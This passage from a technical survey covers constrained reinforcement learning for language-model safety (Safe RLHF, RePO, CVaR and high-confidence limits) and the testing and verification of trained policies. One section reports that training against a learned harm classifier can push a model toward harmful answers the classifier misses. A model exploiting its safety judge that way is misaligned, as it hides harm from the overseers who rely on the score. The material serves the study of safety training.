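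They first wrote the requirement as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a constant that the designer chooses.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each of three rounds, they collected comparisons of the current model's answers, trained new versions of R and C, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, researchers also tried prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

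Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, rating it 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B. On the standard Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and the team's own attacks, so 2.45% is not an estimate of how often the model would give ordinary users harmful answers.

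The three rounds changed the training prompts and the score models as well as the multiplier. To test the multiplier alone, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights on the harm score, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

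### How an average hides harmful answers

Geibel and Wysotzki's cost is 0 or 1, so its average is a probability. The learned cost can be any number, and the negative scores of safe answers offset the positive scores of harmful ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are safe and score −1, and the other 10 are harmful and score +8. The average is (−90 + 80)/100 = −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is harmful. If training then makes the safe answers more cautious, so that they score −5, the average falls to −3.7, but 10 answers are still harmful. At these scores, up to 38% of the answers could be harmful before the average rose above 0.

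Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful answers. A larger d requires a lower average harm score, which often means fewer harmful answers, but it does not bound their share.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as 0 and cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average becomes 0.8 instead of −0.1, and making the refusals more cautious no longer lowers it. The researchers trained two models and measured the average cost and the share of answers with a cost above 0.

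| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmful according to the cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average harm score was almost 7 points below the limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were harmful by the same score. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar averages, but the model trained with Safe RLHF gave more than twice as many harmful answers. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the limit on average but gave harmful answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training with the limit on the average did not make it safer, whereas training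 with RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost C. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that a problem that limits the cost of every answer is equivalent to one that penalizes max(C, 0), provided the penalty can grow without bound. The theorem applies to the problem as stated and doesn't cover the model that training produces. Their program caps the penalty and estimates violations from small batches of prompts, and the models it trained still gave some harmful answers.

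### Limits on the worst answers

Another option is to train on only the worst answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of answers. In the example with 90 safe answers, the average cost is −0.1 over all answers but 3.5 over the worst 20%.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort a model's answers from least to most harmful, before and after safety training, and compare the costs at each percentile. They add up the differences wherever the trained model has a lower cost, and require the total to reach a chosen value κ. The designer can weight the percentiles differently, and putting all the weight on the top ones limits CVaR.

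Chittepu and colleagues prove that if the trained model is no worse than the original at any percentile, reaching κ lowers the weighted average cost by at least κ. The constraint does not enforce that condition, because it ignores percentiles at which the trained model is worse. Suppose half of the original model's answers have harm scores of −1 and half have +1, and training changes these scores to −41 and +5. With equal weights, the total is 20, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the harmful half has become more harmful. They report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero as training converges. Under the CVaR version, large improvements in safe answers no longer count.

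The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, trained with several weightings and three seeds each. The cost model classed 93% of answers as safe after Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR weighting and 92% with equal weights. A version that concentrated on a single percentile reached only 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF even though more of its answers were classed as safe. Its answers also won fewer helpfulness comparisons.

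The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. The standard deviations between seeds were about 7 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample of prompts, so the true average may be above the limit even when the estimate is below it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this sampling error. Its algorithm sets some prompts aside and trains the model using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost. It then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit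 τ, the algorithm returns no model.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either a model whose average cost is at most τ or no model. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent, that the sample average follows a normal distribution, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for large samples, and a version of the theorem for bounded scores does not require it.

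The theorem limits the average cost but not the share of harmful answers. Suppose the model with 90% of its answers at −1 and 10% at +8 takes the test with 4,000 prompts, and the sample has exactly these shares. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.7, so the 95% upper bound on the average is

−0.1 + 1.645 × 2.7/√4000 ≈ −0.03.

The model passes with a limit of 0 and the guarantee holds, even though one answer in ten is harmful. If each answer counted as 1 when its cost was above 0 and as 0 otherwise, the same kind of test would limit the share of answers the cost model classes as harmful.

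In an experiment with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times, and every run returned a model that met the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. The runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

They also trained a Llama model once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%.

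### The harm score is itself learned

These limits all apply to the output of a cost model, which makes mistakes. The final cost model of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 86% of held-out answers as safe or harmful, and it agreed with annotators on which of two answers was more harmful 70% of the time. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier Meta system with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs when they saw a significant difference between the answers, but on only 64.5% of pairs overall.

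Even the zero point of a harm score can be arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model for their high-confidence method on comparisons alone, without the labels that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, because the differences between scores would stay the same. A limit of 0 on the average score therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, even if the model meets it with high confidence.

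Training can also make the score that guides it less accurate. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model starts giving new kinds of answers. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) examines what happens to the harm that such a score misses. Jev is a commercial program that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. On a test set with human labels, it rated 30 of 267 harmful answers safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never rated a safe answer harmful with that confidence. Two other classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 answers, although independent errors would have overlapped on about 3. A second judge therefore catches fewer of these mistakes than one might expect. Of 10 confident misses from the training runs that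 people later confirmed, even the best language models used as judges caught at most one.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses 11% of those. If training removes only the harmful answers the judge catches, the measured rate of harmful answers falls from 8.9% to zero, but 1.1% of all answers are still harmful.

Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they used Jev's probability as the reward. Measured by another classifier, the harm Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, but in most runs it fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught. When they rounded the probability to 0 or 1 in two runs on a Llama model, the harm Jev passed increased in both. Rounding gives the reward the same 0-or-1 form as Geibel and Wysotzki's cost, but the average reward depends only on how often Jev flags an answer. The language model can lower that rate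 by giving harmful answers that Jev misses.

The reported risk also depends on the judge. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train RePO on Alpaca-7B and to evaluate it, and by that score 96% of the answers were safe. GPT-4 classed only 72% of RePO's answers as safe, compared with 51% of Safe RLHF's. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, so the change of judge does not account for the whole drop. Both evaluations ranked RePO above Safe RLHF.

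### New prompts and a changing network

Even if the harm score were perfect, the prompts could change after training. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee can weaken if users rephrase requests to avoid detection or if harmful prompts that were rare in training become common. Safe RLHF covered only single questions and answers, so its results do not show how a model behaves later in a conversation.

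Models that act as agents, using tools over many steps, are even further from this kind of training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found signs that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks. When the researchers added their own safety training, the safety improvement persisted through later training for helpfulness. Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite in chat models, where even harmless additional training could reduce safety.

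The policy is also a neural network whose behaviour changes throughout training. When the policy and the multiplier are updated simultaneously, they may converge only on average, as in Space Traders, where the best policy kept switching between TI and II. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this problem in safe RLHF and proposes a modified update so that the last policy converges too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

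### How developers combine the scores

OpenAI used a different formula for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer's helpfulness h and safety s between 0 and 1 and use their product as the reward:

r = h × s.

Each answer's reward is its helpfulness score h multiplied by its safety score s. An answer that seriously violates the safety policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it offers safe alternatives, because these count as helpful. Each answer is scored separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset a violation on another. But multiplying the scores does not limit the risk of violations, and it can favour mild ones. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, more than a fully compliant answer (s = 1) with h = 0.6.

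Yuan and colleagues compared this training with an older method that rewards correct refusals, in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the model trained the new way as safe, compared with 87% from the other model. The reviewers also found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 was also safer than the earlier model o3, at 90% against 85%, although those two models differ in many other ways. On prompts about biological risks, a separate automated assessment rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

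Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose safety training also included reinforcement learning. Its main safety results are shares of requests rather than average scores. Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones, so about one harmful request in nine was neither refused nor redirected.

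## Checking the trained policy: statistical tests and model checking

Beam's figure of 88.9% describes one model on one set of requests. To estimate a policy's true risk, an evaluator has to freeze the policy, run new episodes under the conditions in which people will use it, and calculate how far the measured rate may be from the true probability. If there is a mathematical model of the system, a proof can sometimes replace the test.

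### From test episodes to a confidence

Each episode of a frozen policy is either safe or contains a violation, so independent episodes are like tosses of a biased coin that comes up "safe" with an unknown probability p. The policy's risk is 1 − p. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) use Bayes' rule to draw conclusions about p from test results.

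Before the test, they treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given p, a particular sequence with s safe episodes and v violations has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᵛ. Since the prior is flat, the plausibility of each p after the test is proportional to this expression. Scaling the curve so that the area under it is 1 gives a Beta distribution, with density

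f(p) = (s + v + 1)! / (s! v!) × pˢ(1 − p)ᵛ.

The confidence that p is at least some required value p₀ is the area under the curve to the right of p₀. If n episodes contain no violation, the density is (n + 1)pⁿ, and the area is

1 − p₀ⁿ⁺¹.

Suppose the requirement is a safety of at least 0.85. After 24 safe episodes, the confidence that the policy meets it is 1 − 0.85²⁵, or 98.3%. After 23, it is just under 98%. For a safety of at least 0.999, reaching 98% confidence takes about 3,900 episodes without a violation. The number of episodes grows roughly in inverse proportion to the risk the user accepts.

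The prior makes little difference here. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs 25 safe episodes instead of 24 to ensure that a policy with a safety below 0.85 passes at most 2% of the time.

Most policies have some violations. If a controller breaks its limits in 100 of 1,000 runs, the middle 95% of the Beta distribution for its risk runs from about 0.083 to 0.120. If the risk limit ω is 0.10, one of the two limits for the feed tank, we can be about 48% confident that this controller is within it. To reach 98% confidence with 1,000 runs, the controller could have at most 80 violations. A controller whose true risk is 0.07 would pass that test about nine times in ten, so an engineer who needs to demonstrate a risk of 0.10 should train for a lower risk.

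Belzner and Wirsing's test checks the confidence after every episode and stops as soon as it reaches 98% in either direction. For some policies, the rate of wrong verdicts exceeds the remaining 2%, which they treat as an upper bound. A policy with a true safety of 0.84 passes if its first 24 episodes are safe, which happens about 1.5% of the time. It also passes if it has one violation in the first 24 episodes and none in the next 12, which adds about 0.9%. These two cases already total more than 2%, and the policy can also pass later. Fixing the number of episodes in advance avoids this problem.

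The arithmetic also assumes that the test conditions match later use, so a thousand runs in calm weather give no bound on the risk in a storm. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that simulation-based tests are more flexible than formal proofs and scale better to nonlinear systems, but that their conclusions depend strongly on which operating conditions the evaluator samples.

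### Choosing a policy by its test result

Designers usually test more than one policy. If they keep the one with the lowest measured risk and report that measurement, they will usually understate its true risk, even though each test is unbiased. Suppose a designer trains ten policies with different value weights ξ, each has a true risk of 0.11, and the limit is 0.10. In a test of 1,000 runs, each policy has about a 17% chance of a measured risk of 0.10 or less. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet the limit is about 84%, and the lowest of the ten measured risks is about 0.095 on average.

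For the tank, Geibel and Wysotzki choose the weight with the highest estimated value among those with an estimated risk below ω. This rule is subject to the same bias. Riskier policies tend to have higher values, so the rule favours policies near the limit, where passing depends on chance errors in the risk estimates.

Testing the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs removes the bias, provided the designer does not choose again when the result is bad. A stricter pass mark also works. If each of the ten policies is allowed at most 80 violations, a policy with a risk of 0.11 passes about once in a thousand tests. If all ten have that risk, the chance that at least one passes is about 1%.

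### Confidence as a training signal

Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training, to set the balance between reward and safety. Their program makes 20 slightly altered copies of a neural network, runs an episode with each, and moves the network towards the copies that did better. "Better" is a weighted sum of reward and cost. If c is the current confidence that the requirement holds and the user demands 98%, the weight on reward is

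max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02,

and the rest of the weight goes to cost. At a confidence of 97% the program only reduces cost, and at 99% it weighs the two equally. In a comparison on one task, a variant that used the measured share of safe episodes instead of the confidence was safer than it needed to be and earned less reward.

The comparison used two tasks. In *Particle Dance*, an agent must stay as close as possible to a randomly moving particle without colliding with it too often. Episodes last 50 steps, and the agent may have at most one collision in one version and four in another. It must stay within this limit with probability at least 0.85. In *Obstacle Run*, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a corner while an obstacle moves at random, and the required probability is 0.9. The required confidence is 98% in both tasks. Belzner and Wirsing trained five times on each task, for 60,000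 and 20,000 episodes respectively.

Every 1,000 episodes, they froze the network and tested it on up to 1,000 new episodes. In *Obstacle Run*, the agents easily exceeded the requirement because the fastest way to the corner also leaves the least time for collisions. In *Particle Dance*, the two goals conflict, and the share of safe episodes settled just above 0.85. Although the test results improved during training, the program could still produce policies that broke the requirement.

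This is expected of a program that uses its whole risk allowance. With 1,000 test episodes, the safety estimate for a policy with a true safety of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.011, which is larger than the policy's margin of 0.01. The test therefore often cannot distinguish such a policy from one that is slightly too risky.

The schedule also produces up to 60 candidates per run in *Particle Dance*. Belzner and Wirsing used the tests to follow the training, but an engineer might stop at the first network that passes. If all 60 were safe in just under 85% of episodes, each would have about a 2% chance of 24 safe episodes in a row, and at least one would pass with a probability of about 70% if the tests were independent. Requiring 50 safe episodes in a row instead of 24 would reduce that 70% to below 2%.

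Belzner and Wirsing list several limitations. They advise caution in interpreting the confidence during training, because it comes from a network that keeps changing and also affects how that network changes. The separate tests do not have this problem. Belzner and Wirsing have no proof that the training converges and no criterion for when to stop improving the reward. The method also needs episodes of limited length, because in a system that runs forever almost any possible accident will eventually happen.

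### Exact probabilities from a model

A model checker calculates the risk of a fixed policy by solving linear equations, without running test episodes. Each state outside the error states has one equation, which sets its risk equal to the average risk of the possible next states.

Suppose training in Space Traders ends with the policy DD, which takes the direct route on both legs. The risk at B is 0.1, so the risk at A is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This exceeds the limit of 0.12.

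To check a neural network policy, a model checker needs the network's action in each state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The tool begins in the starting state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each added state until there are no new ones. States that the policy never reaches take up no memory, so the tool can check a policy even when the full decision process is much larger than the part the policy reaches.

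For a finite model, Storm can also compute the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. Geibel and Wysotzki could not determine this minimum for the feed tank, where 0.062 was the lowest risk their program found. If the minimum is above ω, the designer knows that more training won't bring the risk down to ω.

All of this requires a model with the right probabilities, and small errors in them can add up over many steps, as in the bound on model error. It also requires a finite number of states that the computer can list.

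### Assured reinforcement learning

Mason and colleagues avoid listing every state by verifying a plan before the robot learns the details. In their method, assured reinforcement learning, the designer builds a simplified model, a search finds plans that satisfy the requirements in that model, and the robot then learns without the actions that contradict its plan. If the plan excludes entering Room A, for example, the robot cannot move north when it is directly south of that room.

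In the guarded building, the simplified model leaves 256 choices open, which allows about 4 × 10⁹⁹ plans. Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 of these at random, a tiny fraction, and found 14 that met both of the owners' requirements. They trained robots on three of the 14 and compared the results with PRISM's predictions.

| Plan | Probability of reaching the goal, predicted | Same, after training | Expected reward, predicted | Same, after training |
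|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| None | – | 0.72 | – | 4.01 |

The standard error for plan C's probability is 0.0012, so the probabilities for these robots were clearly above 0.75. The robots with plans also needed only 100,000 training episodes, compared with 20 million for the robot without a plan.

The robot has to find the flags and the hidden strips itself, but the designer has to know how the rooms connect and how likely each camera is to detect a robot on a hidden strip. Mason and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, consider some such knowledge unavoidable.

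Their caveat that a poorly trained robot may break the requirement matters most early in training, before the robot has found the hidden strips. A designer could cover that period by using the directly watched strips in the model. But in the three-room building, even a plan with a single room would then fail, and only a plan to collect nothing would pass.

In a second study, a simulated system helps a person with dementia to wash their hands by giving voice prompts and calling a caregiver when the prompts don't work. The probability of a call must be between 0.05 and 0.20, so that the caregiver visits regularly but not too often. Because this requirement has both a lower and an upper limit, it illustrates the argument that a reward maximiser cannot keep a quantity in a range better than the robot's minimums do. The learner without a plan called the caregiver with a probability of only 0.0004.

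Of 10,000 random plans, 786 satisfied the limits, and Mason and colleagues tried three of them. For one, the predicted probability was 0.17 and the trained system's was 0.18, a difference they attributed to a slightly suboptimal policy. The system was still within the limit of 0.20, but a plan with a predicted probability of exactly 0.20 would probably have exceeded it. The restrictions also increased the training needed here from one million episodes to 100 million, because the plans often forbade prompts, which gave the system fewer chances to learn which voice worked best.

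Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, extended the method to two robots that patrol a simulated nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room three times with probability at least 0.8, keep some battery charge and limit their exposure in one highly radioactive room. Riley and colleagues state that the guarantees apply to the simplified model and may not hold if that model leaves out something important.

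### Action sets that are safe however the robot learns

A guarantee that does not depend on good training has to cover every policy the learner might try. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) computes a set of allowed actions for each state such that any policy restricted to those actions keeps the risk within the limit. The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs. In one example, a robot is given a model of how a janitor moves around a building but has to learn how much fuel it uses on each floor surface.

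Allowing every action that appears in some safe policy can also allow unsafe policies. In Space Traders, allowing the direct legs of both DI and ID would also allow DD, which breaks the limit. Junges and colleagues give a similar example and prove that the number of minimal combinations to exclude can grow exponentially with the number of states. They therefore look for one safe set at a time instead of describing all safe policies at once.

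To find a set, they give every state s a number u(s) and ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, to meet the following:

- u(start) ≤ ω
- u(s) = 1 if s is an error state
- every state has at least one allowed action
- u(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) u(s′) for every allowed action a in s.

The last condition makes u(s) at least as large as the risk of the worst policy that uses only allowed actions. In Space Traders, suppose the ship may take either the direct or the indirect route from A but only the indirect route from B. Then u(B) can be 0 and u(A) can be 0.1, which is within the limit. If the direct route from B is also allowed, u(B) must be at least 0.1 and u(A) at least 0.19, so the solver rejects this set of allowed actions.

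Even a ship that chooses at random within the accepted set has a risk of at most 0.1. An ordinary learner that maximises speed within this set will find DI, which no weighted sum selects. If the solver had allowed both routes from B and only the indirect one from A, the learner would have found the slower ID. Junges and colleagues therefore repeat the process with new sets until the learned policy performs well enough or they can show that it is optimal. They prove that this eventually finds the best safe policy.

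The test problems had between 455 and 1,495 states. On a 625-state version of the janitor problem, the first set already contained the best policy. On the largest problem, in which an explorer has to stay in radio contact, the best cost after seven sets was 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9.

### Shields with a risk budget

A shield restricts a learner's actions for safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that avoids the choice between DI and ID by adding the remaining risk allowance to the state.

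The agent starts with a budget of ω. Each time it chooses an action, possibly at random, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state. An error state has a budget of 1. By induction, the risk from any state is at most its budget.

In Space Traders, the ship starts at A with a risk budget of 0.12. Going direct from A loses one ship in ten, which uses 0.10 of the budget and leaves at most 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022, at B. The ship may then go direct from B at most 22% of the time. If it takes the indirect route from A, it still has 0.12 at B and can always go direct. The budget gives the policy a record at B of the risk taken at A, which thresholded Q-learning lacks.

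The agent can also teleport from A with probability 0.8 and take the indirect route otherwise. This uses the whole budget, so the ship must take the indirect route from B. The result is the optimal mixture, which has a mean time of 11.2. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that acts through the shield meets the limit, and that the best of these policies is as good as the best safe policy if the calculated minimum risks are exact.

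They trained agents with PPO on problems ranging from 81 to more than 100,000 states. The largest was a version of *Pacman* with one ghost and a limit of 0.01 on the risk of being caught. The coins in *Pacman* affect the reward but not the risk, so the shield could ignore them, which kept the calculation manageable. The shielded agents stayed within the limits during and after training on all the problems. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraints, but neither earned good rewards on every problem.

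"Safe during training" still means safe only with the stated probability. The *Pacman* agent trained for 500,000 steps, which is 500 episodes if each ran to its full length. A limit of 0.01 per episode allows about five captures over 500 episodes.

The shield also requires every probability that affects safety, and several newer methods try to relax this requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and requires the policy to be safe for the worst values in the range. Suppose the samples show only that teleporting from A works between 84% and 86% of the time. The ship may then teleport 75% of the time instead of 80%, and its mean time rises from 11.2 to about 11.9. The limit holds with high confidence, and more samples make the shield less restrictive.

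In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. They have to decide how often to recompute it and how much exploration to allow while the estimates are still poor. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model and relies on a neural network to predict risk. Its proof assumes that this learned estimate is accurate, so the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. The theory also covers only deterministic environments.

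### Verifying a neural policy directly

Shields restrict the learner, but a user may receive a network that someone else has already trained. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) calculates an upper bound on the probability that such a network reaches an unsafe state within k steps. The networks in the paper choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the state, and the states are continuous.

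Bacci and Parker divide the states into regions and find the smallest and largest probability of each action within a region. In one region, a car's network might brake with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If only a failure to brake is dangerous there, the calculation uses a 0.3 chance of not braking. When the range is too wide, the program splits the region. A model checker then computes the highest probability of reaching a dangerous state that the ranges allow, and Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability cannot be higher.

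The method assumes a known environment in which each action has a definite effect, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The feed tank has random inflows, so the method would have to be extended to handle it. The method was tested on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, with a limit of three hours per calculation.

| Task | Steps covered | Lowest bound on the risk | Highest bound on the risk |
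|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Following a car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The bounds for a task differ because the regions used to compute them differ in shape and size. Using octagonal regions, Bacci and Parker proved that the ball policy never fails within 20 steps, but one calculation with rectangles only allowed them to conclude that it fails at most 63% of the time. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is unsafe. For the car, computing the best bound took two and a half hours and nearly 17,000 abstract states. The horizons in the table are mostly the longest they could check in the time available.

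Many verification tools check a narrower property, without a model of the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. For instance, a tool can prove that a robot's network never chooses to move forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, even with a limited amount of sensor noise. These tools are the most mature, but Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run. The robot could, for example, turn left into a corridor from which it cannot escape.

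The next table compares the approaches.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it establishes | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test episodes | Independent episodes that resemble later use | A limit on the risk, with a stated confidence | The frozen policy |
| Model checking of a trained policy | A correct, finite model | The exact risk | The trained policy in that model |
| Assured reinforcement learning | Partial knowledge, and a robot that learns to carry out its plan well | The plan meets the requirements | The plan |
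| Safe action sets | Known transition probabilities | A risk within the limit | Every policy that uses only the allowed actions |
| Shield with a risk budget | Known probabilities for everything that affects safety | A risk within the limit | Every policy that acts through the shield |
| Shield learned from samples | Samples from the real transitions | A risk within the limit, with high confidence | Every policy that acts through the shield |
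| Regions with ranges of probabilities | A known environment and a short horizon | An upper bound on the risk | The trained network in that environment |
| Step-wise verification | A range of possible inputs | No unsafe action for those inputs | Single decisions of the network |

### Larger networks

The computing time for the strongest proofs grows quickly. Some tools map all the inputs for which a network acts unsafely, rather than only checking whether any exist. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task in Marzari and colleagues' comparison, an exact map took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method took 0.3 seconds, found about 90% of the unsafe region and had an error of 0.06%. An engineer can use the faster map to decide where the network needs more training, but the roughly 10% it missed could include a state that causes an accident.

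Networks with a memory are harder still to check, because their next action depends on everything they have seen so far. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates violation rates for such networks with a stated error and confidence. In navigation tasks, the average rate was about 1% on a four-by-four grid, 13% on an eight-by-eight grid and below 1% on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. The networks had performed well in training, so their training results would not have revealed the high rate on the eight-by-eight grid. The estimates took milliseconds, whereas exact methods scaled poorly.

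*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a wider move from absolute to probabilistic guarantees to improve scalability, and names large policy models as a remaining bottleneck. Marzari and colleagues list Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, among the open problems. Many verifiers rely on the network being piecewise linear, which a Transformer is not, and a Transformer's output can depend on a history of any length. There is also no table of transition probabilities for what a user will type next. Evaluators of a chatbot therefore have to use test prompts, and the confidence calculated from them covers only prompts like those tested and harm that the judge recognises.
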